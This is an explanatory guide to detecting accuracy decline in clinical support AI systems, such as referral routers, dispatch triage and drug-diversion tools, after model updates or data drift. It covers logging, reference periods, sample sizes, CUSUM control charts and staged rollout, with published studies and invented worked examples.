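# Detecting a decline in an AI system's recommendations after a model update or data drift in clinical support work

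## How a working recommendation system gets worse

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use software to recommend which specialist clinic should get a referral, which caller should get the next ambulance, or which drug record an investigator should open. A *clinical-adjacent system* is software that affects patients' care through its recommendations to administrative or support staff, but does not diagnose or treat patients itself. The *operator* is the staff member who accepts, changes or rejects a recommendation.

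A recommendation system can work well for a year and then become less accurate because someone replaced the model or because the incoming data changed. It usually still produces a recommendation for every case, on time and in the normal format. Researchers have measured a decline in an algorithm of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel. Drug-diversion software has also failed.

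### Four kinds of system, and who checks them

Referral routing software reads a letter or form and proposes a destination. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies of tools that sort outpatient referrals. One model assigned patients' own appointment requests to 28 specialties. Eight of the ten tools were prototypes. The only one in live hospital use, in Chile, flagged 87 misclassified referrals out of 4,472 in seven months.

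Call prioritisation software ranks people waiting for an ambulance or a call back. The evidence on it is limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, found five studies of dispatch support, one of them a randomised trial.

Drug-diversion monitoring looks for staff who steal controlled drugs. According to *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste*, one such product alerts investigators when drug records do not reconcile, or when a staff member discards far more than colleagues do in similar cases. In *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, software that combined dispensing-cabinet data with patient records detected 22 documented thefts a mean of 160 days earlier than existing methods had (the median was 74). The figure covers only thefts the hospitals already knew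 about, so it doesn't show how many others the software would miss.

Record coding software assigns billing codes to what clinicians write. A wrong code can stay in a patient's record and later be used by other software, so coding errors can affect care even though coding looks the most remote from it.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK device regulator. The developer of a diagnostic device must show that it performs as intended throughout its life, and the manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring it in use. Regulators enforce these duties through audits and surveillance obligations.

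Much of the software used alongside clinical care falls outside those duties. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the statute quoted in FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* excludes software for "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers appointment schedules, admissions, billing and population health management. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* also lists software that determines billing codes, analyses insurance claims for fraud or manages bed spaces.

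The exclusion applies to individual functions, so one product can contain both excluded and regulated parts. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains that FDA can bring an excluded function back under device law if the agency finds serious adverse health consequences reasonably likely and meets certain procedural conditions.

The boundary between device and non-device software is unclear and can change. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) revised which decision support the agency considers a device. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that FDA would ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is still unclear how FDA views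 the full range of clinical documentation tools.

Europe treats emergency dispatch more strictly. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act classes a system as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, sets priority in dispatch or triages emergency patients. The duties for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. In examples from the European Commission, a public authority's tool that invites people to screening and judges their eligibility is high-risk, while a tool that only identifies people in need of preventive care can fall outside the same provision. The organisation that runs a referral router or a coding tool may be the only party able to notice a decline.

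### One recommendation, from call to outcome

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in enough detail to trace how it produces a single recommendation. Two Swedish dispatch centres used the tool when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free.

During an emergency call, a nurse works through a structured questionnaire and types notes. Software turns the answers and notes into 2,367 input variables, of which 1,432 stand for words or word pairs in the notes. Failures start at this stage when the mix of callers changes or nurses write differently. If a centre adopted a new abbreviation for breathlessness, the variable for the old word would drop to zero even though patients were as ill as before.

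The model, a large set of decision trees, estimates the chance of four later events, including transport with lights and sirens. A formula then combines the four estimates with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Retraining the model or changing a weight alters the scores of identical calls. The developers used pilot data to set a cutoff that would divide cases about evenly into high and low confidence. If the values it is applied to drift, the split changes even when the cutoff stays the same. The screen marks the patient with the highest score in red or orange, depending on confidence. A display fault could put a correct score beside the wrong name.

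The dispatcher decides after conferring with the nurses. In the trial, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software marked in 80.9% of cases. In the control arm, where the software calculated the scores but hid them, dispatchers chose the patient it would have marked 54.0% of the time. An operator can accept a wrong recommendation or overrule a right one, so the accuracy of the final decision can differ from the accuracy of the tool.

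Last, the ambulance crew measures vital signs, which are used to calculate NEWS 2, a standard score of how ill a patient is. This score supplies the *reference answer*, which is treated as correct when someone evaluates a recommendation. A reference answer can come from a later outcome, as here, or from expert review, and either can be wrong. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* calls manual triage an imperfect standard for judging automated triage. In the Swedish trial, between 11.0% and 14.2% of the ambulance readings were missing, until hospital records reduced the missing share to below 5%. If crews began to record fewer readings, or to record only the sicker patients, the tool's measured accuracy could change even if the tool stayed the same.

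The trial team had worried about drift from the start. A committee tracked the correlation between risk scores and NEWS. It suspected degradation once, early in the study, and the team retrained the model in December 2021. The team updated the model again in June 2024, when the second centre joined. The final analysis found no steady decline in the correlation, which changed by roughly zero per month after an update (95% interval −0.01 to 0.01). It is hard to say whether the early suspicion was right, because retraining took the suspect model out of use.

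### Five causes of decline

X stands for the inputs to a system, and Y for the right answer or later outcome. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | What changes | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Version change | The model, its prompt, its thresholds or the software around it, announced or not | A supplier installs a new language model, and the same letter now goes to a different clinic |
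| Data drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | A children's practice joins the network, and the tool meets many more letters about children |
| Shift in outcome frequency | P(Y), how common each outcome is | A flu outbreak doubles the share of callers who will need a bed |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X), the right answer for the same input | The hospital opens a headache clinic, and letters that belonged in neurology now belong there |
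| Data-feed fault | The transmission of the data, while the patients stay the same | After an interface change the age field arrives blank, and the software reads it as zero |

A model can be updated without the user's knowledge, especially when a supplier hosts it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Updates may not explain all of these changes, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, but the changes would be a problem for a hospital that relied on the earlier answers whatever their cause.

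In data drift, the model stays the same but the cases it is applied to change. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. They counted how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the centre began to apply the model to a much broader population, and the median rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient it stayed at 22, so someone who saw only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the model had broken.

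Equipment changes can also cause data drift. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography scanner, even though the AI model had not changed.

Shifts in outcome frequency often accompany data drift, because P(Y) depends on P(X). For example, if older patients need a bed more often and more older patients call, more beds fill. The two can also occur separately. In the textbook case, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, the proportions of sick and healthy patients change, but each group looks the same as it did last year.

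Concept drift is harder to detect from the inputs, because the letters can look exactly as they did before. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a moved decision threshold as concept drift. For finding the cause of a decline, it is more useful to group it with version changes, because a person moved the threshold and can move it back.

Data-feed faults tend to be sudden. Guan and colleagues contrast the "soft failure" of gradual drift with the "hard failure" that a missing value, a default placeholder or an unreadable record can cause in a single case. Davis and colleagues point out that when a revised data standard has broken an input, correcting the technical error can restore performance without retraining.

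These causes also occur together. A tool that prompts early treatment for sepsis can change the patients' measurements, the tests that clinicians order and the link between the two. Rotalinti and colleagues regard working out how much each cause contributes to a decline as an unsolved problem.

### Correct order, wrong risks

Many systems compute the probability of an event before they recommend anything, and that probability can go wrong in two separate ways. *Ranking ability*, which statisticians call discrimination, is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If 100 patients each have a stated risk of 20%, about 20 of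 them should have the event.

Suppose a tool selects discharged patients for a follow-up call based on their risk of returning to hospital. It was well calibrated when 20% of patients returned. Better home care then cuts the rate to 10%, but the mix of patient characteristics stays the same among those who return and among those who don't. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of returning fall to 0.44 times their previous value, which is the new overall odds divided by the old: (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.20/0.80) = 0.44.

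| Stated risk | Stated odds | True odds | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 2.3% |

The tool still ranks patients in the same order and its AUC has not changed, but every risk it states is too high. If the hospital calls everyone with a stated risk above 20%, its nurses now spend time on people whose real risk is little more than 10%. With 100 patients in each row, the tool predicts 75 returns and about 43 occur, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.57.

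A model can also understate risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis being used in one where 20% do. They also describe a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration deteriorated.

How much this matters depends on how the system uses the score. The Swedish dispatch tool marked whichever waiting patient scored highest, so it only had to rank patients correctly. A tool with a fixed cutoff needs accurate scores. Even then, a change in the ratio of observed to expected outcomes can have more than one explanation. Davis and colleagues saw that observed readmissions may have been falling below expected ones in the last year of a model's record at Vanderbilt, which could mean that the model was getting worse or that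 the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. An average can also hide errors that affect only high-risk patients.

### An invented referral office

This example and its numbers are invented. A tool reads 200 referrals a day and proposes a clinic for each. A coordinator accepts the proposal or changes it. Twenty-one days later, the receiving clinic confirms the referral or redirects it. The tool's *outcome accuracy*, the share of its recommendations that later prove correct, is 92%. The supplier then installs an update, and outcome accuracy falls to 87%.

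The tool made 16 wrong recommendations a day before the update and makes 26 a day after it, but nothing on the coordinator's screen looks different. *Lag* is the time between a decline in accuracy and the moment a given signal can show it. For the clinics' verdicts, the lag is at least 21 days. If the office works every day, the tool will make 210 more wrong recommendations in those 21 days than the old version would have, though the coordinator may catch some of them.

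Four sources of evidence could help the office detect the decline. The first is version comparison, in which the office runs the old and new versions on the same referrals and compares their answers. The second is monitoring the mix of incoming referrals and the mix of clinics the tool proposes. The third is the coordinator's changes, which the office can summarise as a *rejection rate*, the share of displayed recommendations that operators change or refuse (called the override rate in studies of alerts). The fourth is outcomes, meaning the clinics' confirmations and redirections.

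## What to record, and how to set an alarm in advance

The referral office can use its four sources of evidence only if it kept the right records before the update. Suppose a manager notices in June that clinics are redirecting more patients. To find out whether the update caused this, she needs to know which version of the software handled each letter and what the letter contained when the software processed it. Often she cannot reconstruct either afterwards. The hospital's existing logs are little help, because the audit logs of electronic health records track activity in the record system but leave out the use of AI models (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025, *A global log for medical AI*).

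### One record for every recommendation

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model, prompt, threshold and surrounding software | Did the system change, and from which case onwards? |
| Inputs as received | The letter and form fields as they reached the model, with their times | Did the cases change, or did a data feed break? |
| Output and score | The proposed clinic and the stated probability | Does the same kind of letter now get a different answer? |
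| Display | What appeared on the screen, when, and to whom | Did the operator have a recommendation to judge? |
| Operator action | Accepted, changed (and to what) or rejected | Do staff and software disagree more often? |
| Time taken | Seconds from display to decision | Did the operator have time to check? |
| Reason | A short code, with room for a comment | Was the recommendation wrong, or did something else prompt the change? |
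| Later outcome | The clinic's confirmation or redirection, and its date | Was the recommendation right, and how long did the answer take? |

The version field needs to be more specific than a product name, because a supplier can change a prompt or a threshold several times without renaming the product. Each change needs its own identifier and start time.

The record has to contain the inputs as the model received them, because hospitals correct their databases. If a faulty interface delivers a blank age and a clerk later fills it in, anyone who rebuilds the input from the database will find the right age and miss the fault. The record also has to show when each measurement was taken. At an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues studied a model that warns of circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last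 laboratory result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians could have been reassured by the lower score when it only reflected old data.

A recommendation and whether it was displayed need separate fields because software can compute a recommendation that nobody sees. The rejection rate counts only displayed recommendations, so the office can't calculate it properly without the display field.

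A short list of reasons for rejecting a result is usually enough. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on chest X-ray software at two British hospital trusts. The team included staff of the platform's maker. Readers who rejected a result had to choose between incorrect input data, an incorrect result and a poor-quality result. An investigator would check the data feed for the first reason and the model for the second.

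Noori and colleagues propose a common format, MedLog, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The target is the patient or claim that the output concerns, and internal artifacts are intermediate products such as retrieved documents or confidence estimates. The software sends a first message when the model starts, so a run that crashes still leaves a trace. Later messages carry the same identifier and add the output, the operator's response and eventually the outcome to the record. In the referral office, the software could add a clinic's verdict to the right record 21 days after the letter arrived.

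Detailed logs take up space and contain personal data, so hospitals need rules on access and deletion. MedLog can store a pointer to a document instead of the document itself, which exposes less data but only works while the original stays unchanged. An organisation can also keep all records during a pilot or after a major update, and a sample at other times. Deleting records too early can prevent later analysis. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that, so they could report on inputs and model outputs only at the other trust. Under the same rule, the referral office would have nine days after the clinic's verdict before the record was deleted.

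### Logs from New York, San Diego and Vietnam

Noori and colleagues ran MedLog at four sites. The site closest to clinical support work is the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which uses a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Over eight months, MedLog recorded 2,914,264 predictions for 791,319 patients. The model ranked patients only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.646.

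The model's calibration was worst in the evening. It predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. At other times of day it overestimated absences by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the problem could hardly have shown up in the overall figures. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the rest, which suggests that the model had been tuned to a different population. The evening error found through the log may have been present from the model's first day, in which case it isn't evidence of a decline.

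The researchers also matched the dates in the log to US National Weather Service records. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points and the AUC fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56. An office that got an alarm during such a week would have little reason to replace the model.

In San Diego, a language model answered questions from patients' notes for a mandatory report on sepsis care. The log covered 3,766 answers over three months. The system asked the same question several times, so the researchers could measure how often the answers agreed, which was 95.4% on average. When asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, the model gave inconsistent answers at least once for 36.6% of patients. Agreement is a weak proxy for accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time, but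 it can be measured without outcome data and provides a baseline for later versions. The researchers found no sign of drift over the three months, but acknowledged that the study was short.

The Vietnamese pilot followed 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City with a model that used pulse sensor data. Alerts correctly became more frequent as patients got worse, but stayed frequent while patients recovered, probably because the training data contained few recordings from recovery. The system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so nobody can tell from its 3,406 records how often the model failed to raise an alert when it should have. A referral office would make the same mistake if it logged only the recommendations its coordinator changed, because it couldn't calculate what share of all recommendations those were.

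### What counts as normal, and what counts as worse

A *reference period* is a stretch of past operation that the office treats as normal. In the 2024 conference paper *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues call the need for such a period a limitation of the charts they tested, because the system has to run in a stable state before monitoring can start.

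The period should contain only one version, have complete outcomes and cover the ordinary cycle of work. In Vietnam, 39.8% of night alerts carried a probability of 90% or more, against 14.6% of daytime alerts, so comparing a week of nights with a week of days would have shown apparent drift in an unchanged model. For seasonal patterns, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests predicting the expected value for each date and monitoring the difference from it. It also advises monitoring teams to follow hospital news and mailing lists, since many changes are announced there. A dated list of these changes takes little effort to keep and can save days of investigation.

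The referral office uses four weeks of data from before the update as its baseline, covering 5,600 referrals with an error rate of 8%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7.3% to 8.7%. With only 586 cases, it would run from 5.8% to 10.2%, which is too wide for an alarm meant to catch a rise of a few percentage points.

The reference period should stay fixed until someone deliberately changes the system. If the office compared each month with the month before, the error rate could rise by half a percentage point a month for ten months without any single comparison looking alarming. Stable results during the reference period don't prove that the system worked well, because a tool that sent a third of letters to the wrong clinic all year would also look steady on a chart.

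The next step is to choose the smallest decline worth acting on, which can't be determined by statistics. Davis and colleagues warn that drift detection methods can flag differences too small to matter to patients, and that how much error is tolerable depends on how the system is used. They expect poor calibration to do the most harm near the threshold at which staff act. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging a change by its speed, size, cause and impact.

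A test's ability to detect a rise in errors depends on the size of the log. If the New York log were split into two halves of about 1.5 million cases each, and the cases were independent, a standard test would probably detect a rise in errors from 8.0% to 8.1%. In the referral office, that rise would mean one extra misdirected letter every five days, and few managers would withdraw an update for that. In a small clinic, errors could double before any test gave a clear result.

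Converting percentages into daily errors helps in setting the alarm. At 200 letters a day, each percentage point of error adds two misdirected letters, and each of those patients may wait three weeks before anyone redirects them. The managers decide that they could tolerate four extra errors a day while the supplier investigates, but not ten, so they design the alarm around a rise from 8% to 13%. They also decide to review every misdirected suspected-cancer referral individually, because an average gives it the same weight as any other mistake.

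It is better to make these choices before the update, because people who have seen the new figures can easily talk themselves into a limit that the system happens to pass.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The simplest check compares the share of errors in the reference period with the share after the update. The number of cases needed in each period, n, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

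Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will falsely detect a difference 5% of the time. The 0.842 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance that the test will detect a real change of the chosen size.

For a rise from 8% to 13%, the first bracket squared is 7.85. The second bracket is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1867. The difference squared is 0.05² = 0.0025. So n is 7.85 × 0.1867 ÷ 0.0025, or about 586 cases in each period.

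The number of new cases needed depends heavily on the size of the decline. The last two columns show how long the office would take to collect them if it could score all 200 letters a day, or only 20.

| Error rate, before and after | Cases in each period | Days at 200 a day | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 9% | 12,200 | 61 | 610 |
| 8% to 10% | 3,210 | 16 | 161 |
| 8% to 13% | 586 | 3 | 29 |
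| 8% to 18% | 174 | 1 | 9 |

A longer reference period helps a little. With ten times as many old cases as new ones, the office would need about 378 new cases to detect the rise to 13%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. The San Diego log held a median of 63 records per patient, and 63 answers about one patient contain much less information than answers about 63 patients. Noori and colleagues therefore resampled whole patients when they calculated their intervals. In the referral office, letters from the same practice may share a template that causes the same error in all of them, in which case the office would need more than 586 letters.

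It also assumes that the office runs the test once. Managers worried about an update will want to look every day, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data, the chance that an unchanged system fails at least one rises from 5% to about 19%.

### Control charts, and a year in Amsterdam

A *control chart* allows continuous checking by plotting a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits triggers an alarm. Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of variation that the chart has to separate. *Common-cause variation* is the ordinary scatter of a stable process, such as when the office makes 12 errors one day and 19 the next with no change in the software. *Special-cause variation* comes from something new, such as an update or a broken data feed.

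Hospitals have used control charts for other purposes for decades, but experience with AI systems is limited. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods in enough detail to include. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the methods in clinical practice. Of the 39 sources, a third were simulations and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews.

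*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. The model is meant to spare low-risk patients an unnecessary test. From October 2021 to September 2022 it ran in *shadow mode*, which means that it ran on live cases but physicians couldn't see its predictions. The study covered 3,035 emergency visits, and 13.4% of the cultures were positive.

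Each month the researchers calculated the AUC, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds positive cases without flagging many negative ones. They plotted the monthly values on one chart and the size of the change from month to month on another. The AUC averaged 0.78, the Brier score 0.10 and the area under the precision-recall curve 0.41, and no point crossed a limit. The share of patients admitted to hospital did move outside its limits, probably because the pandemic was easing. The model's training data included no COVID-19 patients, and 328 of the visits involved the disease.

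Schinkel and colleagues concluded that the tool was stable and needed no correction. Their charts make a lasting collapse in performance unlikely, but they were not sensitive. A month had about 253 visits and only 34 positive cultures, so the monthly AUC varied between 0.68 and 0.86, and even the lowest value did not trigger an alarm. The researchers also derived the alarm limits from the same twelve months they were checking, so a problem present throughout would have become part of the normal range.

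This is partly due to the choice of measure. Feng and colleagues explain that an AUC has to be calculated from a batch of cases, while each case can be judged individually as an error or not. A chart of errors can therefore change with every scored case.

### The cumulative sum, step by step

If a chart assesses each day or month separately, ten slightly bad days in a row may all stay within the limits. A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, instead keeps a running total of deviations from the expected level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes it as better suited to small, gradual changes than methods that compare windows of time.

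The version for cases that are simply right or wrong is the Bernoulli CUSUM. The office starts the total at zero and updates it after each scored case:

1. If the recommendation was wrong, add 0.486.
2. If it was right, subtract 0.056.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total has reached the limit, raise an alarm.

The two weights come from comparing an error rate of 13% with one of 8%. An error is 0.13 ÷ 0.08 = 1.625 times as likely at 13% as at 8%, and the natural logarithm of 1.625 is 0.486. A correct answer is 0.87 ÷ 0.92 = 0.946 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that is −0.056. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the running total measures how strongly the recent cases support 13% over 8%.

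| Case | Result | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 − 0.056, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0 + 0.486 | 0.486 |
| 3 | Right | 0.486 − 0.056 | 0.430 |
| 4 | Right | 0.430 − 0.056 | 0.374 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.374 + 0.486 | 0.860 |

Almost nine correct cases are needed to cancel one error. At the old error rate, the total falls by about 0.013 per case on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At a 13% error rate, it rises by an average of 0.13 × 0.486 − 0.87 × 0.056, or about 0.0145 per case. With a limit of 4, the expected delay is roughly 4 ÷ 0.0145 = 276 scored cases.

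This planning figure is slightly pessimistic because the division ignores the floor at zero, which raises the total. A fuller calculation gives an average delay nearer 220, though individual delays vary widely. The alarm would take longer if the error rate rose gradually over several months than if it jumped suddenly.

The floor also keeps a good year from delaying the detection of a later decline. Without it, the total would end the year far below zero and would have to climb back up before anyone noticed the decline.

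Andersen and colleagues ask how many patients a hospital has to misclassify before it can detect a drop in performance. For the referral office, 276 cases at the worse rate contain about 36 errors, 14 more than the old version would have made. These counts include only scored cases. If the office relies on the clinics' verdicts, the first will take 21 days to arrive, and it will have 276 within two days after that. If experts instead scored 20 letters a day on arrival, they would reach 276 in 14 days.

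With only 20 scored letters a day, the CUSUM detects a rise in errors sooner than a daily chart. A conventional daily limit, three standard deviations above 8%, would trigger an alarm at six or more errors out of 20. If the error rate rose to 13%, that would happen about once in 27 days. The CUSUM needs about half that time. On an unchanged system, each chart gives a false alarm roughly once in eight or nine months.

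When staff act on a prediction and prevent the event, a correct warning looks like a mistake on a plain CUSUM chart. Statisticians have adapted the method for this case.

### Choosing the limit

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. These figures for the referral office are approximate, with the delay calculated by the division above.

| Limit | Expected delay after a rise to 13% | Average gap between false alarms at 8% | Gap in days, scoring 200 a day |
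|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 276 cases | 4,800 cases | 24 |
| 5 | 345 cases | 13,500 cases | 68 |
| 6 | 414 cases | 38,000 cases | 190 |
| 7 | 483 cases | 100,000 cases | 500 |

Raising the limit by one unit adds 69 cases to the delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. For an office that scores 20 cases a day, a limit of 4 is reasonable, with one false alarm in about 240 days. At 200 cases a day, the same limit would produce a false alarm every few weeks, and staff would soon stop responding. That office can use a limit of 6 or 7, because it collects the extra cases in about a day.

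These figures also depend on the reference rate. If the office took 8% as normal but the true rate had been 10% all along, a limit of 4 would produce an alarm about every 800 cases. The error in the baseline would cause these alarms, even though the software was no worse than before.

Simulation is a sensible way to check the limit, because formulas give only a first estimate. A computer generates a year of cases with an 8% error rate, runs the CUSUM over them and records the highest total. After several thousand simulated years, the office picks the limit that only 5% of them reached. It can then simulate years in which the error rate jumps to 13% and measure how long the alarm takes. It is better to draw the cases from the office's own reference records, because real errors cluster by weekday and by practice in ways that formulas don't account for.

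To set their alarm limits, Luis and colleagues first estimated how often each finding the X-ray software could report should come up in a patient of a given age and sex. They then simulated 5,000 runs of stable software and chose the limit that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. Because they adjusted only for age and sex, a change in how sick the patients were could still set off an alarm.

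A simulation has to include an assumed decline because real examples are usually missing. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains that the reference data define what is stable, so they can't contain examples of drift on which to tune a threshold. A threshold chosen after the decline would fit better but come too late to be useful. Prathapan, a researcher at the FDA, has presented a tool called AIM-CU that instead starts from a false-alarm rate the user considers acceptable. It calculates the chart settings and estimates how long a given change in performance would take to detect.

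### How fast the charts were in imaging studies

The most detailed figures on CUSUM for medical AI come from work on breast imaging by Prathapan's group. Their charts track a daily average, such as the share of healthy patients that the software correctly clears, and have two settings, both measured in standard deviations. The first is an allowance, k, which is commonly set to half the shift one wants to detect. The chart does not count deviations smaller than k. The second setting, h, is the alarm limit.

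In one of the 2024 simulations, performance dropped from 0.86 to 0.83, while the daily values had a standard deviation of 0.05. With k at 0.6 and h at 4, the chart took an average of 26.5 days to detect the drop and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. Raising k to 1 increased the delay to 184 days and the time between false alarms to 8,197 days. The drop was only 0.6 standard deviations, so by the usual rule k should have been 0.3. Higher values suit larger changes and make the chart very slow to detect small ones.

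The group then took real mammograms from 12,800 women without cancer and applied a noise filter after day 60, as a hospital might when it changes its image processing. With 100 exams a day, the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. The chart detected this change in an average of 3.1 days, with 285 days between false alarms. The experiment included no women with cancer, because the dataset had too few, so the rise does not establish that the software improved. A filter that also hid tumours would have produced the same chart.

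In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (July 2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues extended this work with the same collection of mammograms. They examined abrupt changes in the share of exams that the model called negative. When the share shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 exams a day and suitable settings, they expect almost no false alarms in 60 days. They also report that the method can work without knowing which patients had cancer, and that a chart tuned to small shifts tolerates data that don't follow a bell curve.

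The five-day delay applies to a large shift. If the referral office scored 40 letters a day, the standard deviation of its daily error rate would be 4.3 percentage points, and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations would raise errors from 8% to about 14.4%. The rise to 13% that worries the managers is smaller and would take longer to detect. Both studies also introduced the change artificially, on a known day, after a clean reference period. Hospitals seldom have such conditions, so the reported delays are probably closer to a best case.

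### Watching many charts at once

Giving each clinic or patient group its own chart can reveal a failure that an average hides, but each added chart makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the office runs 20 charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm during the year. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, the office should expect one false alarm a year. The same arithmetic applies to the X-ray study by Luis and colleagues, which gave every finding its own chart with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They saw few alarms, and chance alone could account for some of them.

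The office could divide the 5% among the charts, allowing each 0.25%. To make false alarms 20 times rarer, it would have to raise a limit of 4 to about 7, which lengthens the expected delay from 276 to 483 scored cases. A clinic that receives 5% of the letters contributes ten cases a day, so its chart would take 48 days to accumulate 483 cases, plus the wait for outcomes.

Small groups can also cause false alarms. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the gap in AUC between men and women over 18-day periods. In February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311, and the CUSUM briefly rose to 0.231, above its limit of 0.225, before falling back. The researchers think the spike reflected small numbers of patients. The study included only 64 women, or about 11 per period, and the normal range was based on two periods.

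Subgroups are still worth tracking, since the evening patients in New York would have gone unnoticed without a separate count. But a shift in the patient mix doesn't always harm a particular group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports simulations in which large changes in the mix of ages lowered the share of cancers found, though the drop was small in one of the datasets.

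The referral office settles on three formal charts: all referrals, urgent referrals, and letters from the children's practice that recently joined. Each has a limit and a named person who responds to an alarm. Staff can still look at the other clinics' figures once a month, but if one looks bad, they check it against the next month's cases before calling it a decline.

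## Comparing a new model version with the old one

A control chart can raise an alarm only after a new version has handled real cases. If the supplier announces an update and provides a test copy in advance, for example a month before installation, the referral office can run the old and new versions on the same letters and compare their answers before any patient depends on the new one.

### Five steps to a full release

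The office works through five steps, each under more realistic conditions than the last. A bad version does more damage the later the office finds the problem.

| Step | What the office does | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Runs both versions on stored letters with known answers | Lost abilities, broken output formats, errors on rare but serious cases | Anything the stored letters don't contain |
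| Recent local cases | Runs both versions on a random sample of last month's letters | Errors on the current mix of patients | Faults in the live data feed |
| Shadow mode | Runs the new version on live letters and hides its proposals | Blank fields, crashes, slow responses | Changes in how operators decide |
| Limited rollout | Gives the new version a random share of letters while the old version handles the rest | Display faults, changes in operators' decisions, differences in outcomes | Rare errors, and habits that form over months |
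| Full release | Uses the new version for every letter and keeps the old one ready | Problems that appear at full volume or after a long time | Small declines, because no comparison group remains |

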